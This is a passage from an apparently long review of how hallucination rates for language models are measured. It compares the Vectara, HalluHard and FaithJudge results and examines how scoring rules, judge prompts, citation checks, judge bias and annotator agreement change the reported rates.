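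The prompt changed along with the articles. Under the old prompt, the model had to stick to the passage and cover its core information. The new prompt adds a ban on inference, a summary limit of 20% of the article's length, and a sentence for the model to use if it cannot summarise the text. The detector may have changed too. Vectara named HHEM-2.1 as the detector in August, while DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard* lists HHEM-2.3 for the new version.

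The denominator is harder to establish. According to the August page, Vectara computed the old rates from the 831 documents that every model had summarised, but now computes each model's rate from whichever articles that model summarises. Vectara may already have stopped applying the old rule by then, however. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* quotes three old scores with extra decimals, 0.795%, 1.49% and 1.69%. These match 8, 15 and 17 summaries out of 1,006, and none matches a whole number out of 831.

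The new results suggest that the articles account for at least part of the rise. With the same prompt and detector, Vectara found higher rates for high-complexity articles than for simple ones, and generally higher rates for longer articles. But models may not make more mistakes per sentence when an article is long. The rate is per summary, so longer summaries have more chances to fail, and the length limit allows 1,000 words for a 5,000-word article but only about 43 for a 217-word one. The detector might also be less accurate on long texts. To separate these causes, Vectara would have to run the old articles with the new prompt and detector, then change one thing at a time.

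The larger set does give more precise rates. TechRadar reported that GPT-5's rate on the old articles was 0.09 percentage points lower than GPT-4o's. With about 1,000 articles, that is a difference of one summary. A rate of 1.4% on a test of that size has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8% to 2.3%, which covers dozens of places on the August list. With 7,731 articles, a rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points.

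### The detector and FaithJudge

A larger test reduces the error from sampling but not the error from the detector. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested HHEM-2.1-Open, the freely available version, against human labels. Most of them worked at Vectara. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means finding relevant documents and giving them to the model along with the question.)

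Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and a grader that guesses at random scores 50%. When HHEM judged whole summaries, its balanced accuracy was 76.6% on AggreFact, a collection of summaries by older systems, and 69.4%, 64.4% and 52.6% on three collections with summaries by newer models. The lowest figure, from FaithBench, is unfairly low because FaithBench chose its hard cases based on disagreements among detectors that included HHEM. General language models used as judges were not much better. The best of them, GPT-4o, averaged 77.4% across the four collections, compared with 65.8% for HHEM.

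This makes the very low rates on the old leaderboard hard to interpret. When HHEM flags only 0.7% of a model's summaries, at most 0.7% of them can be false alarms. But HHEM could be missing many hallucinations, and the leaderboard doesn't show how many.

Vectara's second leaderboard uses a different grader, FaithJudge. When this judge model grades a summary, its prompt includes, as examples, other summaries of the same article in which human annotators have marked and labelled the hallucinations. Tamber and colleagues tested it on FaithBench, which has ten annotated summaries for each of 75 articles. The judge graded one summary with the other nine as examples. With o3-mini-high as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best grader without examples.

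| Human label | Summaries | Flagged by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 322 (81%) |
| Questionable | 67 | 38 (57%) |
| Benign | 84 | 34 (40%) |
| Consistent with the article | 203 | 27 (13%) |

The 84.0% covers only the rows for unwanted hallucinations and consistent summaries, because Tamber and colleagues excluded the other two as too ambiguous. On a leaderboard, though, FaithJudge has to grade every summary, and its hallucination rate over all 750 would be 56%. The human labels give 53% if only unwanted hallucinations count, and 73% if questionable and benign ones count too. FaithJudge's rate is close to the lower figure partly because its false alarms and its flags on ambiguous summaries offset the 74 unwanted hallucinations it missed.

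FaithJudge needs human annotations for every article it uses, so its set of articles cannot easily grow to thousands as Vectara's main set did. Tamber and colleagues also added two other tasks with annotated examples: answering questions from supplied passages and writing overviews from structured data.

### Conversations with citations

HalluHard tests a less controlled situation, in which the model has to find its own evidence and answer follow-up questions. Fan and colleagues wrote or collected 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the model's first two answers, a second language model plays the user and asks a natural follow-up question, so every conversation has three answers. For all but the programming questions, the prompt requires a citation for each factual claim.

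For grading, a language model first extracts the claims that come with a citation. A judge model then searches the web for each cited source, in up to five rounds, and reads the full text where it can, including PDFs. It checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

One of Fan and colleagues' examples is a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", among other things. The cited paper exists and the citation is correct. But the paper stresses that reference answers should not change over time, so the claim is a hallucination.

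This is a strict standard. For legal claims, the judge's instructions treat partial support as no support, and a wrong year in a citation is enough to fail an otherwise correct claim. The standard is lenient in other respects, because the grader for legal answers skips expressions of uncertainty and statements without a citation. A false statement without a citation therefore doesn't affect the rate. The result is best read as the share of cited claims that fail a careful check of their citations, not as the share of everything in the answer that is false.

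Programming answers seldom cite sources, so Fan and colleagues grade them differently. They count a whole response as hallucinated if it tries to install a nonexistent package, imports something that does not exist, or calls a function in a way its package does not allow.

To limit costs, the evaluation covered 100 questions from each of the three cited subjects, all 200 on programming, and at most five claims per answer. The published rates are therefore based on 500 of the 950 conversations. The models date from the second half of 2025.

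| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

The number of turns in a benchmark's conversations also affects the rate. In law, research and medicine, rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes. In the research conversations, they found that between 4% and 20% of a model's incorrect first-turn references came up again later. In programming, rates fell with each turn because the requests became narrower. A conversation might begin with a request to build something and end with a question about one slow query. With five turns instead of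 three, the average could be higher for law and lower for programming.

The form of the question also affects how often models abstain. In a side experiment, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions, some about obscure artworks and papers and others about things that do not exist. The models abstained much more often than in the long conversations, and more often on invented subjects than on obscure ones. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* calls the obscure subjects a "dangerous middle zone", where a model has seen enough to attempt an answer but not enough to get the details right. A benchmark that tests abstention only with invented subjects could therefore make a model look more careful than it is.

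Fan and colleagues checked their judge against two postgraduate students on a little over 120 claims from ten research answers. The judge agreed with the students' joint verdict on 97.0% of references, and on whether the source supported the claim in 87.9% of cases. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively. This is reasonable evidence that the judge is reliable on the research questions, but Fan and colleagues did not test it this way on law or medicine.

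### What web search changes

On HalluHard, search lowered the average hallucination rate of both models tested with and without it. GPT-5.2-thinking's rate fell from 53.8% to 38.2%, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 60.0% to 30.2%. Reports that search raised hallucination rates are true only for particular subjects. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking's rate rose by 2.1 points in law, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 3.3 points in programming.

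Neither increase is good evidence of harm. If one treats the claims and responses as independent, each difference is about 1.2 or 1.3 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. Search did not help GPT-5.2-thinking in law or Claude Opus 4.5 in programming, but it helped both models considerably in research and medicine. Changing the amount of reasoning had larger effects than the two increases above. In law without search, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high.

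On the research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a missing or wrongly cited source from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking, and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. The share of claims that the source did not support also fell, but less for GPT-5.2-thinking (from 73.8% to 51.6%) than for Claude Opus 4.5 (from 83.9% to 29.5%). With search, GPT-5.2-thinking mostly cited real papers but often attributed claims to them that they did not contain.

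Part of the gap between the two models may come from their choice of sources. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. Claude cited encyclopedias and similar sources much more often, while GPT more often cited the papers. So a model can lower its hallucination rate by citing pages it can read more easily, although a researcher might prefer the original paper. Vectara's test avoids this problem by giving every model the same document.

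Search also has a large effect on recall tests, but with search they no longer measure what the model knows. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5-thinking with search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions or answers are faulty, so there is almost no room left for improvement. OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows rates from 1.0% to 5.7% on FActScore for five models. The chart without browsing includes two more models, so the ranges are not directly comparable, but the lowest rate was 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with it.

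Anyone who publishes a rate should therefore state whether search was on. HalluHard has results with search for only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because the judge could not open the links, and the open-weight models because those models' interfaces have no built-in search. A reader who compares each company's best score would be comparing two models with search and four without.

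### Claims, responses and averages

HalluHard's average also combines rates measured in two different units. It is the simple mean of the rates for four subjects, but law, research and medicine are scored per claim and programming is scored per response. Claude Opus 4.5 with search has almost the same rate in medicine (29.2% of claims) as in programming (29.0% of responses), but these figures describe very different amounts of error.

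If each claim in a response has the same probability p of being false, and errors are independent, the probability that a response with n claims contains at least one false claim is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being hallucinated, a response with 30 claims has a 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, chance of containing at least one hallucination. A publisher could therefore report the same answers as 2% hallucinated by counting claims or 45% hallucinated by counting responses. The rate per response would be 18% with 10 claims in each response and 87% with 100.

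If 29.2% of the claims in HalluHard's medical answers are hallucinated, the formula gives about 82% of responses with at least one hallucination, even if each response had only the five claims that the judge checked. With rates counted per response, Claude Opus 4.5 would look by far the least likely to hallucinate in programming, instead of about as likely as in the other three subjects.

False claims may not be independent, because a model that misunderstands a question is likely to make several related mistakes. In the example with 30 claims, the rate per response could range from 2%, if every claim in the affected responses is false, to 60%, if no response contains more than one false claim.

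A study of nursing documentation found a mean hallucination rate of 2.35%, but 8.56% of the same samples contained at least one hallucination. If errors were independent, these figures would imply about four claims per sample. If the samples had more claims than that, the errors must have been concentrated in relatively few of them.

The choice between a rate per claim and a rate per document depends on how people use the output. For someone who looks up one fact in a long answer, the chance of a hallucination is close to the rate per claim. A nurse who signs a whole note is responsible for everything in it, so the rate per document is more relevant.

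The unit also affects comparisons between models. In HalluHard, models that reason more tend to write longer answers with more references. GPT-5.2's legal answers yielded 1,267 claims without reasoning and 1,477 with high reasoning effort, even with the limit of five claims per answer. HalluHard checks a fixed number of claims, so a long answer does not count against a model in the three cited subjects, though it can in programming.

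### Changing the prompt

A model may answer a question differently when the tester presents it in another way, even if the task, the unit and the grader stay the same. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) call this prompt multiplicity in *Rethinking Hallucinations*. They gave 16 models several versions of each question from eight multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated what they call ambiguity, the share of questions on which a model's answer changed between versions.

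One question from Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, describes a pregnant woman with fever and joint pain who is being tested for Lyme disease. Two related models, Llama3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct, both chose the wrong drug. When Ganesh and colleagues changed the order of the options, Llama3-8B's answer varied, but Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary benchmark would record the same error for both models.

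For the largest model from each of six families, the results on three benchmarks were as follows.

| Benchmark | What changed | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Med-HALT | Order of the answer options | 31% to 61% |
| Wiki-FACTOR | Wording | 37% to 47% |
| TruthfulQA | Order of the worked examples in the prompt | 17% to 23% |

Reordering the answer options on Med-HALT made five of the six models change their answer to at least half of the questions. Rewording, tested on Wiki-FACTOR, changed fewer than half of the answers. A changed answer doesn't always change the verdict, since a model can switch from one wrong option to another. Many of the changes on Med-HALT were probably of this kind, because the models' accuracies were between 28% and 35%.

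The measure is also sensitive to the number of versions, because a single different answer makes a question ambiguous, so adding versions can only increase how many questions count as ambiguous. If a model gives the same answer to nine of ten versions, the question counts as ambiguous, even though two versions picked at random would agree about 80% of the time. Ganesh and colleagues therefore also use this probability of agreement, and treat a question as stable if the probability is at least 80%. By that standard, models consistently gave the correct answer to only 15% to 20% of the questions in TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, while their ordinary accuracy was 25% to 30%.

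Overall accuracy nevertheless barely changed. On Med-HALT, its standard deviation across versions was between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points, because the questions a model newly got wrong with one version were offset by others it newly got right. Models with the same accuracy can also differ greatly in how predictable their answers are. Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both had an accuracy of about 35%, but their ambiguity was 61% and 31%.

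These experiments used only multiple-choice questions and fairly old models, none newer than Llama 3. Current models may well be steadier, so the percentages should not be applied to them. Ganesh and colleagues also did not check whether the automatic rewording preserved the meaning of every question. Rewording still changed answers when they added a search step. The search step reduced errors overall, but a reworded question often led the search to a different document, which changed the answer.

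### From benchmark to everyday use

A benchmark can rank models under fixed conditions. If every model gets the same articles, prompt and grader, and the test is large enough, a clear difference in the rate is evidence that the models differ at that task. In HalluHard, for example, the rate for the Claude 4.5 family fell from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus in all four subjects.

The conditions can be narrow, however. *HalluWorld* (2026) includes results for 12 of its hardest combinations of task level and text format. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 0% on two of them and 56% on another, with a mean of 20% across the 12. That mean depends on which combinations are included.

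For the same reason, a benchmark cannot measure how often users encounter hallucinations. That depends on what they ask, and benchmark makers choose questions for other purposes. Fan and colleagues wanted questions that would remain difficult for new models, and Vectara changed its articles partly because too many models had nearly the same low rate. Both choices make it easier to tell models apart but probably raise the rate above what most users experience.

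Suppose a model hallucinates in 1% of its answers to everyday questions and in 60% of its answers to requests for detailed claims about obscure subjects. Its overall rate is about 4% if those requests make up 5% of what people ask, and about 19% if they make up 30%. Choosing between these figures would require records of what people actually ask.

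## Experiments that rescore the same answers

Two benchmarks usually differ in their questions, models and scoring, so researchers can't tell from the gap between their rates how much the scoring contributed. They can measure its effect by scoring the same answers in several ways. Three studies from 2026 did this. The first varied how unclear verdicts were treated, the second varied the definition in the judge model's prompt, and the third varied the rules for which errors count.

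### Unclear verdicts

In the preprint *The Scoring Problem in Multi-Model LLM Benchmarks*, five models each answered 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection that plays on common misconceptions. A judge model graded the 3,950 responses. The preprint compares three methods of handling abstentions, policy refusals, and responses on which the judge reached no clear verdict. The overall hallucination rate was 8.9% under the most lenient method and 31.3% under the harshest.

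Unclear verdicts, which made up 22.4% of the responses, seem to account for nearly all of this spread. Adding them to the 8.9% gives exactly 31.3%, so the lower figure appears to count only clear hallucinations, while the higher one also includes every unclear case. If so, abstentions and policy refusals made almost no difference here, although they can matter a great deal on a test such as AA-Omniscience.

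Three people then reviewed 100 of the unclear cases and found that 77% were hallucinations the judge had missed. Adding 77% of the unclear cases to the clear hallucinations gives a rate of 26.1%, which the preprint uses as the true rate. Compared with that rate, ignoring unclear verdicts understates hallucination by 17 percentage points, and counting them all as hallucinations overstates it by 5.

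The 26.1% estimate is uncertain. If the 100 cases were a simple random sample, the margin of error on the 77% would put the overall rate between about 24% and 28%. The check also covered only unclear cases, so the estimate depends on the judge's clear verdicts all being correct. If 5% of the responses the judge passed were hallucinations, the rate would be more than 3 percentage points higher.

The judge's verdicts were unclear for 34% of Llama 70B's responses but 12.5% of Claude Sonnet's, so a rule that ignores unclear verdicts favours Llama. A second judge, a Claude model, graded the same responses and left 13.7% of verdicts unclear, compared with 22.4% for the first judge. Across the six combinations of two judges and three rules, GPT-4o's hallucination rate ran from 7.2% to 27.8% and Llama 70B's from 9.8% to 43.8%. The gap between the two models' lowest rates was 2.6 percentage points,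 and the gap between their highest rates was 16.

The ranking of the five models changed five times across the six combinations. That count doesn't show how much the models' rates changed, because two models with nearly equal rates can swap places after a small change. With 790 questions, a rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

How borderline answers are scored matters less for models that give few of them. Helmholtz HZI's *Score Calculation* describes a test in which 57 models responded to 200 invented species names. When only moderate or extensive inventions counted as hallucinations, the weakest models hallucinated on about 65% of the prompts. When limited answers also counted as partial hallucinations, the highest rate rose to about 92%. The best models stayed at about 0.5% or below under both scoring rules.

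### The definition in the judge's prompt

Valjakka and colleagues tested what happens when a judge model applies a different definition from the one the benchmark needs. Their faithfulness formula counts an answer as a hallucination if even one of its claims is not supported by the reference, while their factual-correctness formula allows true additions. The two formulas differ most when the reference is very short, because almost any full-sentence answer then adds something to it.

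Three small models each answered 300 questions, and a human annotator labeled the 900 answers for factual correctness. The annotator found hallucinations in 401, or 44.6%. Seven judge models then graded the same answers using different prompts. With the faithfulness prompt, the judges had to flag any claim the reference did not support, without using outside knowledge. With the factual-correctness prompt, they had to flag a detail missing from the reference only if it was false.

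The annotator found hallucinations in 134 of 300 answers from Llama-3-8B, a rate of 45%. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 raised 110 false alarms and missed one hallucination, which gives a rate of 81%. With the factual-correctness prompt, it raised 20 false alarms and missed 13 hallucinations, which gives a rate of 47%. GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of 300 answers from Mistral-7B when it used the faithfulness prompt.

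The rates below cover all 900 answers and follow from the error counts that Valjakka and colleagues published. The human rate is 44.6%.

| Judge model | Faithfulness prompt | Factual-correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.2% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 58.1% | 41.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57.9% | 35.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 56.6% | 18.6% |
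| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.1% | 44.1% |

A judge can mislabel individual answers and still produce a rate close to the human one. GPT-5-mini raised 58 false alarms and missed 66 hallucinations, and these errors nearly cancel out in its 43.7% rate.

The factual-correctness prompt was also longer than the faithfulness prompt and took the judge through a series of yes-or-no questions, which might have helped by itself. To check this, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short version of the factual-correctness prompt and a structured version of the faithfulness prompt, and ran all four on GPT-5-mini. The definition was clearly the main cause of the difference in labels. Changing it changed the labels of 30% of the answers with short prompts and 34% with structured ones, while changing only the layout affected 4% under the factual definition and 10% under the faithfulness definition.

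Another test removed the extra details from answers, and the judge graded them again with the faithfulness prompt. The share of sound answers it flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. These true additions therefore explain more than half of the false alarms in that test.

A more capable judge did not remove the problem, because most of GPT-5.4's false alarms were probably not failures of ability. It flagged unsupported claims, as the prompt required. Those flags count as errors only because the benchmark measured something else, and following the prompt more exactly would not correct that mismatch. With the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 raised only 27 false alarms on the Llama answers, and the better prompt reduced them to 17. It may have interpreted the instruction loosely, but Valjakka and colleagues did not establish why the two models differed. They also did not have people label the answers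 for faithfulness, so the data cannot show which judge would be better at assessing it.

The judge model's capability does matter once the prompt contains the right definition. With the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5.4 missed 47 of the 401 hallucinations and Llama-3-8B missed 260. Every judge, including Llama-3-8B, had passed a preliminary check on six simple cases, so Llama-3-8B could apply the definition to easy examples but often failed to do so with real answers.

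Older automatic methods did worse. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. Even with a cut-off tuned to these answers, it missed 195 of the 401 hallucinations and wrongly flagged 63 other answers. A correct answer written as a full sentence shares few of its words with a one-word reference, so the cut-off has to be very low to accept it, which also lets through wrong answers that share a word or two with the reference. The tuned cut-offs were between 0.03 and 0.07, while the published studies that Valjakka and colleagues reviewed used 0.3 or 0.5.

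An entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, erred in the opposite direction, flagging 468 of the 499 sound answers at the usual cut-off. A full sentence seldom follows from a reference of one or two words, so the method amounts to a very strict faithfulness rule.

The experiment used answers from only three small models, and a length limit cut off 258 of the answers. Judges also agreed less with the annotator on longer answers. With the factual-correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of the shortest answers and 18% to 19% of the longest complete ones. Judges may therefore be less reliable on the long responses that people get from current chatbots.

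### Bias in judge models

A judge model may also be more lenient with some models than with others. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judge models ranked answers to medical questions, and each favoured its own. The judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the rest of the panel did. Neither the quality of the answers nor their position in the list explained the difference.

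Some of a judge's apparent favouritism towards its own answers may come from a lack of knowledge. A model that answers a question wrongly is likely to approve the same mistake when it acts as judge, whichever model made it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by comparing how a judge votes on its own answers and on another model's. After this correction, 51% of the examples from earlier research remained statistically significant, and these accounted for almost 90% of the total self-preference.

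Telling a judge who wrote an answer can also bias its scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints chosen from a shared pool, which left no writing style to recognise. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. With labels, judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another's, even when the label was false. Hiding the author is therefore a sensible precaution, but it is probably not enough for ordinary text, because explicit knowledge of the author did not explain the bias on medical answers.

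Length is another source of bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, grew with answer length, possibly because long answers are harder to assess. Using several judges does not remove a bias they all share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judge models' ratings of wordiness correlated with response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters.

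Most of these studies measured preferences or quality scores, so the effect on a hallucination rate is uncertain. The data from Valjakka and colleagues allow a small check, since two of their judges also wrote some of the answers. With the factual-correctness prompt, Llama-3-8B missed 63% of the hallucinations in its own answers, 51% in Gemma-2-9B's and 76% in Mistral-7B's. Gemma-2-9B missed 33% in its own, 28% in Llama's and 40% in Mistral's. Neither judge missed an unusually high share in its own answers, but two small models are not enough to rule out that other models favor their own.

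### Strict and permissive citation rules

Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, gave 100 questions about orthodontics to five models that could not search the web. Of the 500 responses, 457 contained at least one citation. A program searched for each cited work in the PubMed and Crossref databases. It either found the work, finished searching without finding it, or failed to finish because of a technical error.

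The study's permissive rule counts a citation as a hallucination whenever the program did not verify it. The strict rule counts a citation only if the program completed a search and found nothing. When the study's other kinds of error are included, the hallucination rate is 89.8% under the permissive rule and 74.2% under the strict rule. The difference comes from 78 responses whose only recorded fault was a citation that the program failed to look up. Technical errors affected 24% to 43% of citations, depending on the model, and the permissive rule counts all of those citations as hallucinations.

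The strict rule can be wrong too, because the databases do not include every book, guideline or preprint. Allaf and Ozcan therefore checked by hand all 143 digital object identifiers (DOIs) in the responses where the program had verified nothing, and found that none existed. This is good evidence that the strict rule worked for those citations, but the check does not cover citations without a DOI.

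Lookup errors matter far more when real fabrications are rare. A January 2026 preprint by İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no identifiable work. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) audits the same papers again and puts the share of fabricated references at 0.14%, or 13 out of 9,012. The first program had extracted citations from PDF files, where it lost spaces and joined identifiers to the text that followed. İlter could match 731 of the 939 citations it had flagged to entries in the papers' source files, and none of those 731 was fabricated.

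The second audit also covered 16 papers from which the first had extracted nothing, so it was not a pure rescoring. The 0.14% is also a rate for references in published papers, not a model's hallucination rate. But the re-audit shows that a missing database record is poor evidence of fabrication when most references are real. After the improved lookup, 49 references were candidates for fabrication, and they included only 5 of the 13 actual fabrications. The other 8 counted as partial matches because their titles were similar to those of existing works. Two fabricated references carried the correct identifier of the work they distorted.

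Other studies handle missing records by changing what counts as a hallucination. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counts a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches fail to find it and it contains details that are verifiably made up. Of 904 references that appeared to cite computing-education venues, 239 had no matching title in the database, but the paper treats these only as possible hallucinations.

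*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes research by Zhao and colleagues that counts only the increase in unmatched references over the level before language models came into use. They estimated that about 147,000 hallucinated citations appeared in four large collections of papers in 2025. The method avoids blaming AI for gaps that already existed in the databases, but it assumes that those gaps have not grown, and it cannot identify which references are fabricated.

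Studies also disagree about how to score citations of real works that get a detail wrong. HalluHard's judge fails a legal citation for a wrong year. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) treats a wrong detail as an ordinary error if the citation still points to the same work, and as a fabrication if it identifies a different one.

Naboulsi's study also shows that scoring errors can hide an effect as well as inflate a rate. The judge's web search deteriorated during the study, and the judge failed to confirm works that exist, so Naboulsi presents the rates from that period as upper bounds. The study tested whether models fabricate more citations when asked for citations than when asked for an equally long answer. The estimated difference was 12.6 percentage points with the original scoring and 28.4 with the corrected scoring.

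### Counting only serious errors

Allaf and Ozcan also sorted the errors into three severity tiers by what could happen if an orthodontist acted on them. The clinical tier holds errors that could change a treatment, such as an invented protocol or a wrong force value. The operational tier holds invented appliances, which could waste time or money. The epistemic tier holds untraceable citations and findings credited to the wrong person, which mainly make the advice harder to check.

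Of the 500 responses, 65 (13.0%) contained an error in the clinical tier, 98 in the operational tier and 420 in the epistemic tier, with some responses in more than one tier. The overall rate of 89.8% therefore mostly measures how the models cite. Llama 3.3 averaged 10.8 citations per response, and the program confirmed 49% of them as untraceable. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 3.0, of which 16% were untraceable.

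| Model | Permissive rule | Strict rule | Clinical errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 50% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 64% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 78% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 79% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 16% |

Allaf and Ozcan conclude that overall and clinical rates rank the models differently, but their figures support this only weakly. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 swap places, but they were just one point apart to begin with, and the models rank in the same order under the strict rule as they do for clinical errors. The gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 27 points to 6, but it grows in relative terms, since Llama's rate is 1.4 times Claude's under the permissive rule and 1.6 times for clinical errors. The study shows more clearly that 100 questions were too few to separate the models on clinical errors, since no two models differed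 significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

The 13.0% depends on how many questions contained an invented element, so it does not estimate how often orthodontists would receive harmful advice. Allaf and Ozcan put an invention into 45 of the 100 questions. It was the subject of 20 questions and a detail in 25 otherwise realistic ones, such as a made-up bracket system listed among real systems. Clinical errors appeared in 26.7% of the responses to these 45 questions and in 1.8% of the responses to the rest. If only 5 of the 100 questions had contained an invention, the same two rates would give about 3% overall.

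Part of that contrast comes from the coding rules, which count invented protocols only in responses to questions with an invented element. The type of invention also largely determined the error's tier. Among these questions, those on skull measurements and biomechanics mostly contained made-up protocols, concepts or equations, and 70% of the responses to them had a clinical error. The questions on cases and landmark studies contained made-up citations, people or trials. None of the responses to those had a clinical error, because the scheme puts errors of that kind in the epistemic tier.

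Allaf and Ozcan drew up the tiers themselves after the main analysis, and no outside clinician rated the individual responses. They left invented appliances out of the clinical tier, which is debatable because, as they acknowledge, an orthodontist who chose a nonexistent appliance over a suitable one would have made a clinical error. They recalculated the clinical rate with six different boundaries. It was 11.4% with invented protocols alone, 24.8% with appliances added to the reported definition, and 43.6% with everything except untraceable citations. Under all six, most responses that counted as hallucinated had no clinical error, but the overall rate was 2 to 8 times the clinical rate, depending on the boundary.

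The study also shows, on a small scale, the problem that Valjakka and colleagues found with faithfulness prompts. An automatic rule flagged 53 responses for numbers without a verified source. The two authors reviewed them and judged the numbers wrong in 9 responses, acceptable in 36 and impossible to decide in 8, so treating every unsourced number as false would have been wrong most of the time.

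### How large the effects are

| Study | What changed | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Scoring Problem in Multi-Model LLM Benchmarks* | Treatment of unclear cases | 8.9% | 31.3% | 3.5 |
| Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5.4 as judge | Definition in the prompt | 47.8% | 86.4% | 1.8 |
| Valjakka and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Definition in the prompt | 44.1% | 49.1% | 1.1 |
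| Allaf and Ozcan | Citation rule | 74.2% | 89.8% | 1.2 |
| Allaf and Ozcan | All errors or clinical ones only | 13.0% | 89.8% | 6.9 |

Studies with low starting rates can show larger ratios, because a rate of 48% can only about double before it reaches 100%. In percentage points, the new prompt for GPT-5.4 had a larger effect (39 points) than the treatment of unclear cases on TruthfulQA (22 points). The largest ratio is also the hardest to compare with the others, because it comes from counting only clinical errors, which measures something different from the overall rate. The other changes are competing ways to measure the same thing.

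Scoring can matter more than the choice of model. GPT-4o's hallucination rate on TruthfulQA varied by 21 points depending on the scoring method, while the highest rates for GPT-4o and Llama 70B differed by 16 points. In the orthodontic study, counting only clinical errors instead of all errors lowered the average rate by 77 points, while the best and worst models differed by 27 points under the permissive rule.

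More checking would remove some of these differences. When a verdict is unclear or a lookup fails, a person can often settle the factual question, as the annotators did for the TruthfulQA responses. But checking cannot settle whether a true detail missing from the reference should count as a hallucination, or whether an invented appliance is a clinical error. The publisher has to make those decisions and tell readers what they were.

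Rescoring the same answers does not show the effect of anything that changes the answers, such as web search, a longer conversation or a differently worded question. Kalai and colleagues found that models abstain more often when the prompt states a penalty for errors, so applying a penalty to old answers does not show how a model would score if the prompt had stated that penalty.

The effect of a scoring rule also depends on the answers. When GPT-5-mini graded Llama-3-8B's answers, switching from the faithfulness prompt to the factual-correctness prompt raised its agreement with the annotator from a kappa of 0.45 to 0.81 on TriviaQA, but only from 0.71 to 0.82 on HotpotQA. Most of the HotpotQA answers were hallucinations, so there were fewer sound answers for the faithfulness prompt to flag by mistake. A ratio from one study therefore cannot be used to convert rates on another benchmark.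 To find out how much of the disagreement between published rates comes from scoring, researchers would have to apply the same set of rules to answers from several benchmarks.

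## Studies of agreement between human annotators

When Valjakka and colleagues counted the errors of judge models, they treated one annotator's labels as correct. To test those labels, a second annotator independently labelled 300 of the 900 answers and agreed with the first on 271 (kappa 0.81), so the two disagreed on 9.7%. With the factual-correctness prompt, Claude Opus 4.7's labels differed from the first annotator's on 12.4% of the full set, only slightly more. Some of the errors that Valjakka and colleagues attribute to the judge are probably mistakes by the annotator.

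### From near-perfect agreement to almost none

The highest agreement figures come from Arabic question answering. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared task, a competition in which several teams test their systems on the same data. One of its two datasets, HalluScore, has 827 questions with responses from 17 models. Two annotators labelled each response as hallucinated or not by comparing it with a verified answer and supporting evidence, and their kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model. Their instructions also settled a common borderline case in advance by classing a hedged wrong answer as an ordinary error, not a hallucination.

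A verified answer can make a difficult case easy to judge. One model was asked what year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University and replied "In the year 1945". According to the verified answer, he graduated that year from the University of Damascus, so the model had accepted a false premise. An annotator who checked only the year might have passed the response.

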